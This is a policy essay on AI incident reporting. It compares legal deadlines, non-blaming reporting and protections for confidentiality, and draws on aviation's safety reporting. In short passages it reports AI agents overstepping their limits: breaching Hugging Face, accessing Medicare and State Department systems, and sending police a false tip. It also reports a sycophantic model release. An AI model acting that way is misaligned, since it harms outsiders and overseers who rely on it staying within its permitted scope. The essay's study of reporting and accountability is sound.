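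| AI Act, Article 73 | Developer tells the national authority | No | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Incomplete first report, completed later | Report is not in itself an admission of liability, according to Gazeta Prawna |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Developers of the most capable models that signed the code tell the EU's AI Office | No | Serious incident involving the model | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Updates every four weeks; final report within 60 days of resolution | EU confidentiality rules |
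| SB 53 (California) and RAISE Act (New York) | Developer of a frontier model tells the state | No | Critical safety incident | California: 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York: 72 hours, from January 2027 | California allows amended reports | California exempts reports from public-records requests |
| SAFE (draft) | Members tell affected organisations, customers and the exchange | Yes | Unauthorised access to outside systems, breaches of confidential information, some near misses | Affected organisations: as soon as possible. Customers: 72 hours for a credible data exposure. Exchange: 4 business days | Public report within 30 days where appropriate; update on repairs within 90 | Confidential reports, but no safe harbour |
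| Federal key practices (voluntary) | Organisation that trains or evaluates agents tells affected parties, NIST and NSA | Yes, and to government | Control incident or near miss | No fixed number of days | Timelines, transcripts and lessons learned | Silent on privilege |
| GDPR, Article 33(2) | Processor tells the controller | Yes | Personal data breach | "Without undue delay" after awareness | Details can follow | None stated |
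| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturer tells national and EU cybersecurity bodies, and affected users | Yes, and to the regulator | Actively exploited vulnerability or severe security incident | 24 hours for an early warning; 72 hours for a fuller notice; no fixed time for users | Final report 14 days after a fix for a vulnerability, or a month after the fuller notice for an incident | Reporting does not by itself increase liability |

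A safe harbour, which SAFE lacks, is a legal promise that a company will not face certain penalties because of what it reports.

Most of the fixed deadlines are for reports to a public authority. Rules on notices between firms tend to use phrases such as "without undue delay", although an early warning between firms can do the most to prevent further harm. The only fixed deadline in the table for telling customers is SAFE's 72 hours, which covers exposed data but not a model that has started to make mistakes.

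The AI Act at least requires deployers to inform the developer first, which is a useful order. Gazeta Prawna stresses that a company can't simply switch the tool off, delete the wrong result and restart. Under Article 20, a developer that believes a high-risk system breaches the Act must in turn correct, withdraw or disable it and inform deployers. If the system presents a risk, the developer must also investigate the causes with the deployer that reported it, where there is one. This comes close to a legal duty to run the joint investigation that the insurer and its supplier need, but the insurer's claims agent is probably not a high-risk system. The Act's list of high-risk uses covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, and does not mention checking claims for duplicates.

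Article 73's 15 days run from the day when the developer "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the serious incident, so a developer's deadline may start running before it knows of the incident. Suppose an employer discovers on 1 March 2028 that its recruitment tool has been unlawfully rejecting disabled applicants, and tells the developer on 12 March. If the 15 days start when the employer becomes aware, the developer must report by 16 March, four days after it first heard. If only the developer's own awareness counts, it has until 27 March. The wording allows either reading. A developer that wants to be safe should require its customers to notify it promptly, and make it easy for them to do so.

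Data-protection law treats the same situation differently. A controller has 72 hours to notify its regulator after becoming aware of a breach. Under the European authorities' guidelines, it normally becomes aware when its processor tells it, so the processor's delay does not use up the controller's time. The guidelines also say that the processor should not wait to assess the risk before telling the controller, because that assessment is the controller's job. Firms could copy this rule for AI. The developer of the insurer's model would say that an update may have affected how the model reads claims, and the insurer would judge how serious that was for its business. Some developers already have this duty under the GDPR when they handle personal data for a deployer, but only if the failure is also a data breach.

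The Cyber Resilience Act sets the shortest deadline, and its first notice can be short because a fuller one follows within 72 hours. A company with a single 15-day deadline is tempted to spend all 15 days writing a complete account. In November 2026, a panel of experts convened by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended cutting California's deadline from 15 days to 48 hours and widening the range of incidents that companies must report, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The wider range may matter more than the shorter deadline, because state officials found that the Hugging Face breach did not meet the current definition of a reportable incident, so a shorter deadline alone would not have required a report.

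After 48 hours, a company may still be wrong about what happened. Two days after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI didn't know that its agents were involved, so it couldn't have reported that. A short deadline works only if a company can mark its notice as provisional and correct it later without being accused of misleading the state. California already allows amended reports. New York's governor described that state's deadline as 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred, so a slow determination could delay the report there too.

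Elsewhere in the United States, whether developers must disclose a failure depends largely on the kind of harm it causes. CNA found no broad legal duty on developers to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. All 50 states have laws on breaches of personal data, and some federal laws cover industries such as healthcare and finance. A bill in Congress would require reports of behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight.

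SAFE would cover more of the relationships that matter, because deployers, developers, cloud companies and toolmakers could all join. Axios reports that the draft requires members to keep prompts, records of tool use, permissions and credentials from an incident, and makes an event reportable even if the agent believed it was in a simulation. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) adds that the exchange would focus on learning rather than blame, and that members' existing legal and contractual duties would still apply. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, runs the alliance.

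SAFE is still a proposal, and in September the Open Secure AI Alliance's web page *AI security has to be built in the open* listed it as a request for comments. Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) reports that more than 100 companies have joined the alliance, including Microsoft, Mistral and Hugging Face, but not Google, Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, told a conference that hundreds more companies were waiting for approval, but conceded that some members would ask whether sharing was best for their own company. The membership gap is more serious than the fact that SAFE is still a draft, because agents from OpenAI and Anthropic caused all four of the incidents below, and SAFE's deadlines would not have applied to any of them.

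### Four incidents in 2026

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the affected party knew |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breach of Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July | By 16 July, from its own detection |
| Access to Australia's Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | By 10 September | 10 September |
| False tip to Philadelphia police (Anthropic) | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October |
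| Visa forms on a US State Department website (Anthropic) | May and August | By October | By October |

OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face breach, published on 26 August, gives the dates of the attack and of the company's discovery that its agents had probably carried it out. The discovery came a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face's public announcement. To hear quickly in such a case, a developer needs a contact point that strangers can find and someone who compares reports of unexplained intrusions with the developer's own test schedule. The technical report appeared 37 days after the discovery, a week later than SAFE's draft would allow for a preliminary account, although OpenAI had already disclosed the main facts in July.

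The Medicare case took much longer. An OpenAI agent accessed the portal, which belongs to Services Australia, the agency that runs the country's public health insurance payments, and OpenAI told the government 84 days later. The total doesn't separate the time OpenAI took to detect the access from the time it then took to decide to report it. If OpenAI detected the access in early September, its main problem was monitoring, but if it did so in July, it held back a warning for weeks. An agency that receives a late notice should therefore ask for the detection date, and a developer that was slow only to detect the problem has good reason to volunteer it.

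The Philadelphia dates are good enough to compare with the rules. Nine days from detection to notice would meet a 15-day deadline but not one of 72 or 48 hours. Even instant notice on 28 September, the day of detection, would have reached the police 72 days after the event. The police complained about the whole period without separating the time before detection from the time after it, and an affected party cannot act on a warning it has not received, whatever the reason for the delay.

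In the remaining case, a practice copy of a government form failed to load, and Anthropic's model found the real form on a live State Department site and submitted it there (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). It filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. The department processed none of them and said that its systems were never compromised. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government and made it public in October, at least four months after the May applications. The August applications suggest that nobody had noticed the May ones, or that whoever had noticed did not stop the test. Either way, a warning inside Anthropic in May could have prevented the August applications.

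Soon after the disclosure, the White House's new task force on advanced AI said that developers must disclose incidents "immediately". If that means immediately after the developer finds out, it leaves the same gap as the statutes.

The visa forms and the police tip also show how a rule about whom to tell can miss people. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the federal key practices ask organisations to notify parties whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, including those it passed through to reach its final target. Yet the Philadelphia police found no unauthorised access to their systems, and the State Department said the same of its own. Both had received false information through a web form that anyone may use. Read literally, the advice might cover neither of them, even though the key practices treat unauthorised communication with outsiders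 as a possible control incident. SAFE's triggers have a similar gap. A better test is whether the agent's action reached someone outside the organisation who would want to know.

According to The Vanguard USA, the key practices call for sharing details with the public, where appropriate, "as early as feasible". Public notice can reasonably wait when it would expose an open security hole, but that risk should rarely delay a private warning to the affected party, who may need the information to close the hole.

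Some of the delays that the Mitiga co-founder gives in his TechRadar article are better documented than others. His 72 days for Philadelphia match the dates in the police statement, but cover only the time until Anthropic detected the tip. His 84 days for Medicare match the interval from 18 June to 10 September. He also writes that Google took roughly four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May, but he gives no exact dates, so the figure is only approximate. He estimates that there have probably been over 80 such incidents, based on his own count from laboratories' reports and other documented cases. The laboratories have disclosed roughly 30.

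The verified dates do support one of his arguments. He says that companies typically keep logs for 90 days, so the evidence may disappear before the notice arrives. An organisation with that policy would have had six days left to save its records after an 84-day delay, and nine after the 81-day delay in Philadelphia. A late warning can also hurt the developer, which may need the affected party's logs to find out what its agent did. Organisations exposed to agents can cheaply reduce this risk by keeping access logs for longer than the delays seen in 2026.

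GovAI observes that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, AI companies, companies whose systems agents had breached, and government evaluators. GovAI does not list mandatory reports among these sources. That may partly be because authorities keep such reports confidential, as happened with OpenAI's notification to the EU. The public record therefore probably understates what regulators know. The four cases also include only incidents that somebody found and disclosed, and undiscovered delays are likely to be longer.

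### What customers heard when a model got worse

All four of those warnings went, or should have gone, to outsiders. The record of warnings to customers is thinner and consists largely of postmortems, the developers' own accounts of what went wrong.

OpenAI finished releasing the flattering version of GPT-4o on Friday 25 April 2025. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model had done well in automated tests and in small trials with users, though some expert testers had said it felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test specifically for flattery, and it decided to go by the test and trial results. By Sunday, feedback from users and its own monitoring had convinced the company that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday.

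The expert testers noticed first, and OpenAI overruled them. After the release, users' reactions helped the company see the problem within about two days, which is fast. But OpenAI acknowledged that it had not announced the update in advance, because it expected the change to be subtle. A business that saw strange answers from the model that weekend had no notice that the model had changed. Like the insurer, it might have started rewriting its own prompts.

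Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes problems that took longer to discover. Between August and early September 2025, three separate infrastructure bugs lowered the quality of its Claude models' answers. One, which began on 5 August, sent some requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for a different purpose. At first it affected 0.8% of requests to the Claude Sonnet 4 model. A routine change on 29 August raised that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Another bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

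Users noticed the problem first and began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their complaints from the usual level, and it opened an investigation only in late August. Its own evaluations did not show the decline that users described, partly because the models often recover from a single mistake. Its privacy rules also restricted engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. Anthropic published its explanation on 17 September, 43 days after the first bug began.

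The misrouting bug helps explain why customers may notice a problem before the developer does. Once the system had sent a user's request to a wrong server, it tended to send that user's later requests there too. An average over all users would hide this. Suppose that the model normally gets 4% of answers wrong, that 0.8% of requests go to a bad server, and that the bad server adds 50 percentage points to the error rate. The overall rate rises from 4% to 4.4%. The developer would need to grade about 20,000 answers to be reasonably sure that this rise was more than random variation. A customer whose requests all went to the bad server would see about half of them fail and could notice within an hour.

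A complaint from a single deployer can be better evidence than it looks, especially if the deployer says when the trouble began and which requests failed. In its postmortem, Anthropic asked users to keep sending feedback directly and promised better tools for investigating that feedback. A developer could compare complaints by server, region and model version instead of counting them all together. Three complaints from customers on one server should worry the developer more than thirty scattered across the whole service.

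A case from 2026 was different because the developer had made the change on purpose. For reasons of national security, Anthropic quietly downgraded certain requests to a model it released on 9 June. Two days later, the company promised to tell users when it rejected or downgraded a request (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). Anthropic knew about the downgrades from the start because it had designed them, so the whole delay was in telling customers.

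A developer may have reason to stay silent about such a measure, since someone seeking help with a weapon could use each notice to learn which wording gets past the filter. But a legitimate deployer that receives a weaker answer without explanation may blame its own software, or rely on a result it would otherwise have checked. If the developer discloses only that a request received restricted treatment, and not why, the deployer gets what it needs and an attacker learns relatively little.

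None of the deadlines in the comparison of rules would clearly have applied to the flattering model, the misrouted requests or the quiet downgrades. Nobody had to establish that anyone was seriously hurt, that an agent had left its limits or that data had leaked. For ordinary declines in quality, customers depend on what their contracts require and what developers choose to announce.

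## What "non-blaming" means

Developers are more likely to announce a decline in quality, and deployers are more likely to admit that their prompts may be faulty, if neither expects the other to use the information against them. People who propose AI reporting schemes therefore often promise that reports will be non-blaming, meaning that nobody will use them to punish the reporter or establish fault. In practice, the term covers four promises, and a firm can make some of them without the others.

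| Promise | What it means for the insurer's warning | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody blames individuals | Neither firm disciplines the clerk, the author of the prompt or the engineer who released the update for an honest mistake | Retraining, or moving someone to other work |
| The report does not assign fault | The notice gives the model version, the dates and the number of cases, and leaves the cause blank | A later investigation into the cause |
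| Nobody punishes the reporter | The developer does not suspend the insurer's account, raise its price or end the contract because of the notice | Changes to the product, or limits on its use, for safety reasons |
| Nobody owes compensation | The insurer and the developer give up their claims on each other for any money lost | Claims by anyone else |

Suppose the insurer sends its warning, rechecks its old payments and finds 15 duplicates of $4,000 each that the clerk never saw, a loss of $60,000. Both firms can keep the first three promises in full and still disagree about who should bear that loss. Neither breaks a promise if the insurer asks the developer for the money and the developer refuses. They would settle the question under their contract, or in court, using the prompt's history, the tool logs and the developer's tests.

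A manager may feel punished by a $60,000 claim, whatever the lawyers call it. One way to tell whether the other firm has punished the reporter for reporting is to ask whether the reporter is worse off than if that firm had discovered the problem itself. By this test, cancelling the contract out of annoyance at the notice is punishment, but an ordinary claim for the lost money is not, because the same money would have been due either way.

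The test has a gap, because some failures would never come to light without the notice. A firm that keeps quiet about one may never face a claim. The first three promises make it less risky for a firm to send a warning, but staying silent can still be safer.

The two firms could go further and waive their legal claims against each other, but they could not waive anyone else's. If the update had instead made the agent refuse valid insurance claims as duplicates, the insurer would still owe those policyholders their money, whatever it had agreed with the developer.

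### How the Aviation Safety Reporting System works

In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into high ground on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same ground. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed to pass the warning to TWA. The crash led to the creation of the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes how it works.

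1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic, flight attendant or anyone else sends a report of an actual or potential safety problem to NASA, which has no power to penalise them.
2. NASA screens the report. It passes information about crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and information about accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates them. These reports keep their names. NASA also sends urgent hazards to the FAA and other interested parties, after removing the names.
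3. NASA cuts the reporter off from the report. Each form has a strip with the reporter's identity, which NASA stamps with the time and returns without keeping a copy. Analysts also delete details that could identify anyone else in the report.
4. NASA publishes a selection of the anonymous reports in an open database and sends out alerts about hazards.
5. The FAA neither asks for the reports nor uses them in enforcement. If it learns of a violation from another source, it acts as usual and may formally find that the person broke the rules. But it imposes no fine and no suspension of the person's licence if four conditions hold.

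The violation must have been inadvertent and must not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA must not have found the person in violation during the previous five years. The person must also use the returned strip to prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* (2026), the pilot Gabriel Accascina describes a report he made to NASA. Another radio call had drowned out the part of a controller's message that distinguished "you are cleared" from "remain clear", and he clipped the corner of a restricted airspace, thinking he had permission. Nobody was hurt. The FAA could still have recorded the violation, but it would have waived the penalty. He also told NASA in the report that the two phrases are easy to confuse on a busy frequency.

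ASRS keeps only some of the four promises. NASA does not look for fault, and the FAA does not punish an honest reporter, but the FAA may still find fault separately. The circular does not mention compensation. If Accascina had frightened a passenger who then sued, his report to NASA would not have ended the lawsuit.

Much of the protection is policy rather than law. The waiver of penalties appears in an advisory circular that expressly lacks the force of law, although TinyFish, a company that sells AI agents for use on the web, calls it "statutory". Only the ban on using the reports in enforcement also appears in a binding federal regulation. The scheme depends heavily on habit and on NASA's record, which is good. According to NASA, the system has collected more than 1.4 million reports since 1976, issued over 6,000 alerts and never revealed a reporter's identity. Its analysts are retired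 controllers and mechanics and active or retired pilots, and NASA does not let them hold a continuing job with the FAA or an airline.

### Just culture and blameless postmortems

Aviation specialists mostly avoid promising "no blame". The Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by a working group of airlines, unions and regulators, calls a no-blame culture "neither feasible nor desirable", because a few unsafe acts are deliberate and a blanket amnesty would lose the respect of staff. The group recommends a *just culture*, which punishes gross negligence and wilful acts but not honest mistakes. In a foreword, the psychologist James Reason says that organisations that have tried to draw this line judge only about 10% of the actions behind bad events to be culpable. He offers this as a general indication and cites no study.

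The European Union wrote just culture into law in Regulation 376/2014, on the reporting of events in civil aviation. The regulation protects front-line staff from punishment for actions, omissions or decisions that match their experience and training. Member states may not start proceedings over an unintended breach that they know about only because someone reported it, unless their criminal law requires otherwise. Companies may not penalise their own staff, or workers contracted from another firm, on the basis of a report.

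The regulation does not excuse wilful misconduct, or a manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk combined with a profound failure to take the care that the situation plainly required, if that disregard and failure cause foreseeable damage or seriously compromise aviation safety. Neither exception depends on how bad the outcome was. An engineer who switched off a payment check to meet a deadline, knowing that nothing else would catch an error, might not be protected even if no money was lost, while a colleague whose careful edit to a prompt cost $60,000 probably would be.

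That distinction is hard to apply fairly once the outcome is known, because people who know how an event ended overestimate how predictable it was. The Leiden psychologist Patrick Hudson describes this hindsight bias in *Drawing the Line*, written for the Dutch debate on aviation reporting. He proposed that the aviation industry and the public prosecution service jointly list unacceptable behaviours in advance and review the list as reports came in. A developer and a deployer could do the same before their first incident, when neither knows which of them the list will put at a disadvantage.

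Software engineers have a similar practice, the *blameless postmortem*. After a failure, the people involved write down what they did, what they saw and what they expected to happen, and the company promises not to punish them for it. John Allspaw, then at the online marketplace Etsy, described the method in 2012 in terms borrowed from just culture, and Google's engineers later published their own version. A blameless postmortem assumes that everyone acted sensibly on the information they had, so the reader looks for faults in the information, the tools or the process. According to TinyFish, the practice requires people to tell the truth.

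A postmortem that blames no individual works within one company because its writers and readers have the same employer. It works differently when sent to another firm. Suppose the developer sends the insurer a postmortem explaining that its tests before the update included no duplicate claims. The developer may think this report is non-blaming because it blames no engineer, but the insurer's lawyer will read it as evidence that the developer tested too little. A report can therefore avoid blaming individuals and still assign fault to the company that wrote it.

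### What happened to reporting when protection changed

The clearest before-and-after case is Denmark, where the aviation regulator had to release the contents of pilots' and airlines' reports in 1997 under freedom of information law. Christensen (2007), the regulator's director of quality and analysis, says in the presentation *Learning from Incidents* that operators criticized the regulator and accident investigators stopped sending it extra information. There were half as many reports in 1998 as in 1996.

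Parliament responded with a law that came into force in August 2001. It made reporting compulsory, made it illegal for the authorities to disclose the reports, and barred prosecution of reporters based on their own reports. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) describes the limits. Reporters must file within 72 hours, and the immunity does not cover accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. People who fail to report can be fined. An employer may still retrain a controller or take them off duty to restore safety, but not as a penalty.

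Denmark presented its first results in *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System* (2003), a paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization. Reports about flight operations rose by more than 75% over the old system. In 2002 the regulator received 3,617 reports in total. About 24% of them, or roughly 870, concerned air traffic control and were of a type that, according to the paper, people had not previously reported. The total then held steady, averaging about 3,700 reports a year up to March 2007.

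The Netherlands had the opposite experience. In 1998 a Delta Air Lines crew abandoned a take-off at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport when they saw another aircraft being towed across their runway. Prosecutors brought a case against three controllers, and the court found them "not to be devoid of blame" but did not punish them. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, estimated that controllers then sent in 50% fewer reports, according to Julian Moxon in Flight International. Eurocontrol was campaigning for legal protection at the time, and a workshop it had held with the European Commission cited the Danish law as a model. Even so, a trial and a finding of fault seem to have been enough to reduce reporting, without any punishment.

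These figures depend on both how many events happen and what share of them people report. If 100 events happen and people report 20, a 75% rise gives 35 reports. People could now be reporting 35% of the same 100 events, or still reporting 20% of 175 events. The count alone therefore cannot show whether flying became safer. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Airline Close Calls* quotes the New York Times on the same problem in the United States, where near misses in NASA's database more than doubled in a decade, and it was unclear whether safety had worsened or reporting had improved.

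In Denmark the second reading is unlikely, because danger would have had to rise by 75% in the year the law changed. But the law introduced three things at once, and any of them could account for the increase: a duty to report backed by a fine, secrecy for the reports, and immunity for the reporter. The earlier collapse is better evidence about secrecy, since the regulator lost half its reports when disclosure was the main thing that had changed, but it is weaker evidence about immunity.

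A fall in the number of reports is also ambiguous. Christensen counts 23 Danish reports of private pilots entering runways without permission in 2002, 52 in 2003, 31 in 2004, 18 in 2005 and 9 in 2006. Reports probably rose in 2003 because a safety campaign the regulator ran in autumn 2002 had taught pilots to recognise and report the problem, and later fell probably because there were fewer incursions. But reports would also have fallen if pilots had grown tired of filing them. Whittingham's *Inconvenient truths* (2022) reported that regulators were worried about a decline in voluntary reporting that exceeded the drop in flying during the pandemic.

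A change in what the authorities can detect will also change the number of reports. In the 1980s the FAA installed software that automatically flagged controllers who had let aircraft come too close together, and the sociologist Michal Tamuz studied how such surveillance affected safety reporting in a 1987 article. The conditions of ASRS suggest why it would have an effect. Once a computer has recorded an error, the FAA will learn of it anyway, so the controller no longer gains anything by staying silent and may avoid a penalty by reporting to NASA. Reports of the errors that the software detects may then increase for reasons that have little to do with trust, while other errors remain as easy to hide as before.

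Amy Edmondson's 1996 study of eight nursing units in two American hospitals gives some evidence on error reporting inside an organisation. Over about six months, nurses and doctors collected data on medication errors, and staff answered a survey about their teams. Contrary to her expectation, units whose staff rated their managers and working relationships more highly had higher rates of detected errors. The rates differed about tenfold between the highest and the lowest unit. An interviewer who did not know the error rates then found that staff in the high-rate units talked about mistakes more openly. Edmondson's interpretation was that they caught and reported more of their errors. With only eight units, the pattern could be partly chance, and nobody knows how many errors went undetected. Still, the finding should make a developer suspicious of a deployer that never reports anything.

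In a later study, Anita Tucker and Edmondson observed 26 nurses at nine hospitals dealing with everyday failures such as missing supplies. In the great majority of cases, the nurses fixed the immediate problem and carried on without telling anyone who could remove its cause. They were busy and patients needed them, and fear had little to do with it. An insurer's employee who rewrites a prompt without telling anyone is doing the same thing, and a promise not to punish anyone would make little difference.

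### Does the aviation model fit two companies?

The argument for copying aviation has several premises, and the evidence for them is uneven.

1. People close to the work see dangers that others miss. This is as true of an insurance clerk as of a pilot.
2. Fear of punishment keeps some of them quiet. The Danish and Dutch figures support this for aviation, though Hudson adds embarrassment, loyalty to colleagues and the belief that nothing will change.
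3. Protection brings in more reports, and better ones. Denmark's increase is consistent with this. So is the American experience after controllers received a voluntary programme of their own. Rosenkrans (2012), in *Voluntary Revelations*, reports that they sent far more reports than before and that ASRS officials found them more candid and detailed.
4. Reports lead to repairs. The evidence is thinner here. Hudson cites a study of a petrochemical company in which near-miss reports concentrated on hardware and design, while actual accidents had more organisational causes. Staff seemed to report what they thought management would fix.
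5. A developer and a deployer are in much the same position as a regulator and a pilot.

The last premise is the weakest. When the FAA waives a fine, it loses little because it gives up only a sanction that it alone could impose, but an insurer that waives a claim gives up $60,000 of its own money. The FAA seldom causes the events that pilots report, whereas the developer that receives the insurer's warning may have caused the problem and has a reason to dispute it. Pilots also share the danger they report, while nobody at the developer loses anything directly when a customer's agent pays a claim twice.

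A direct warning cannot be anonymous either. ASRS protects reporters by passing on the lesson without identifying them. NASA can delete an airline's name from a report about a confusing radio phrase without losing the lesson. But when a developer and a deployer have to repair a fault together, the developer needs to know which customer, version and requests were involved, or it cannot find the event in its own records.

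NASA's *Supporting Statement*, its 2025 request to continue collecting reports, says that they come "from individuals and not business entities". The aviation evidence is therefore most relevant to what happens within each firm. It supports protecting the clerk who tells her manager that the agent is approving duplicates, and the engineer who admits that an update went out with too little testing. Without those conversations, neither company would have anything to warn the other about. But the evidence is much less informative about whether the insurer's legal department will then let the email go out.

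Aviation companies pass on their employees' accounts of mistakes in large numbers, at least to a recipient that cannot fine them, has no claim against them and removes the names. NASA expected its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) to receive about 126,000 reports in 2025, about 107,000 of them (85%) through airlines and other partners that forward reports from their own staff schemes. An AI equivalent would need a similar recipient. Cost need not be an obstacle, since NASA puts its contract for processing the reports at about $3 million a year.

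Second, the FAA runs separate programmes for companies. In a circular on voluntary safety schemes, the FAA (2020) explains that it forgoes enforcement when a company detects its own violation, discloses it and promptly corrects it so that it does not recur. An earlier circular (FAA, 2009) generally excludes individual airmen from the disclosure programme for companies. A pilot has to show that the violation was inadvertent and report it within 10 days, while a company also has to fix the problem. A developer could offer deployers similar terms by not suspending a customer that discovers its own breach of the usage rules, reports it and corrects it. This would still only remove the sanction, and any claim for money would remain open.

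ASRS never had to deal with those claims. A pilot who drifts into the wrong airspace and harms no one worries mainly about their licence, while two companies with a contract may worry most about a lawsuit. *That Was Close! Reward Reporting of Cybersecurity "Near Misses"*, a proposal to copy aviation's system for computer security, identifies both civil and regulatory liability as obstacles to learning.

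One Danish rule, though, would work well between two firms. Pilots and controllers often report events caused by each other. SKYbrary explains that a pilot's report does not incriminate the controller as long as the controller reports the same event. Each side therefore has to file its own report to keep its protection, and has a reason to file promptly because the other may already have done so. The firms could write this rule into their contract. If the insurer reported the duplicates and the developer knew of two similar complaints but said nothing, the developer would lose the benefit of any promise about how the insurer may use the developer's notices.

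### Who loses when a report carries no blame

The main objection to non-blaming reports is that they can protect the wrong people. A victim may never learn what happened if the only full account is confidential. A careless firm could file a notice after each failure, claim credit for its openness and change nothing. Hudson, who favoured wide immunity, acknowledged that a public prosecutor also represents victims and makes sure the public learns what happened and why. According to SKYbrary's article, the Danish statute is the country's only law that guarantees immunity from prosecution for an otherwise punishable offence. A parliament may grant air traffic controllers immunity because it wants them to report their mistakes, but the case seems weaker for a company that profits from the system that failed.

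Wei and Heim give the usual reply that, in the industries they reviewed, few systems aim at both learning and accountability because the two goals require conflicting designs. A voluntary system in which companies report to the body that fines them will probably receive few reports. They suggest that governments may need several systems with one goal each. In the longer version of their paper, they pair a voluntary scheme for sharing safety lessons with a separate one in which citizens report problems and regulators can conduct audits in response.

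In Denmark, the law required people to report to the regulator itself, and the number of reports still rose, so a separate agency is not always necessary. But the regulator did need a law that stopped it from using or disclosing what it learned. The events of 1997 show that its assurances alone were not enough. Wei and Heim's finding covers how common each design is, not how well each works.

Separate systems answer the objection only if the accountability system has its own sources of facts. The FAA can do without NASA's reports because it has radar, controllers and inspectors. In a comment on Accascina's article, Justin Philip Flores argues that controllers can see what is happening without a report, while an oversight body for AI would depend on what developers volunteered. He also doubts that lawmakers would offer AI companies the immunity that pilots have. His first point is more serious.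 If a regulator has no audits, no right to see logs and no complaints from the public, a confidential learning scheme may be the only source of the facts, and protecting it would then shield the careless firm.

Citizens' reports alone cannot fill the gap, because the people harmed may not know that an AI system was involved. The duty to tell affected third parties therefore has to be separate from any learning scheme, so that a firm cannot meet it by filing a confidential report. The duty not to destroy the underlying records should also be separate. A non-blaming rule can reasonably cover the notice and the discussion that follows, but if it also covered the payment logs, the insurer could lose the evidence for its own $60,000.

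TinyFish criticises the SAFE draft for asking for candour without offering immunity. The draft leaves the legal rights of regulators and affected parties intact, so a plaintiff's lawyer can demand the evidence that a company preserves to help others learn. TinyFish predicts that rational companies will therefore be less candid.

Part of this criticism is right. SAFE has no equivalent of NASA, no promise from any regulator to waive penalties, and no settled governance. Accascina makes the related complaint in CircleID that the draft admits governments only as "non-controlling observers", so the exchange would belong to the industry whose failures it collects. He recommends that reports stay confidential and lessons become public by default, and that the company involved should not be the only judge of whether publication is safe.

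But the clause about legal rights is less open to criticism. ASRS also preserves an injured person's right to sue, and a scheme that removed it would do what critics of non-blaming reports fear. SAFE could keep that clause and add a neutral custodian and relief from regulators' penalties. Its members would then have roughly the protection an airline has under the FAA's disclosure programme, but they would still need to know whether a court could make them hand over the notice itself.

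## Protecting what a warning says: confidentiality, evidence and enforcement

Suppose the developer's update also made the insurer's agent refuse some valid claims as duplicates. On 20 March it refuses a policyholder's claim for a damaged roof, and she sues. Her lawyer asks for everything the insurer wrote to its model supplier. The most useful item may be the early warning of 6 March, which records when the insurer first noticed a problem and perhaps a manager's guess that the prompt was to blame. She can use it to argue that the insurer kept using the agent for two weeks after learning it was unreliable. Without the warning, she would have to establish what the insurer knew from payment records and the clerk's memory.

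Hoefer describes the same conflict in reports to government. A candid report shows what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew at the time. That information is as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next failure.

### Four kinds of protection

| Protection | How it works | What it leaves exposed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confidentiality | Whoever receives the warning may not publish it or pass it on | A court can usually order either firm to produce it, and the recipient can still use it against the sender |
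| Privilege | The holder may refuse to give a communication to a court or an opponent | The events themselves, which the other side can prove in other ways; sharing the communication often ends the privilege |
| Use restriction | The recipient may read the warning but may not use it for stated purposes, such as enforcement | Purposes that the restriction does not list, and the same facts from another source |
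| Enforcement relief | A regulator reduces or waives penalties for those who report | Lawsuits by private parties, and action by any other regulator |

Most of these protections would do little against the policyholder's claim. A confidentiality agreement between the insurer and the developer does not excuse either of them from obeying a court order. A promise between the two firms not to use each other's notices in litigation does not bind her, because she never agreed to it. If an insurance regulator waived its fine, that would not affect her claim. Only a privilege would keep the notice from her lawyer, and a message from a claims manager to a supplier does not normally qualify for one. NASA's aviation scheme, which combines confidentiality, a use restriction and a waiver of penalties, does not create a privilege for the pilot's own account either.

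### A privilege for hospital error reports

Congress created a privilege of this kind for American hospitals in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. In 1999 the Institute of Medicine had estimated that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 hospital patients a year, and recommended legal protection for reports about them. Under the Act, a hospital can send accounts of errors and near misses to a patient safety organisation, an outside body that the federal health department lists for this purpose. The organisation compares reports from many hospitals and advises them.

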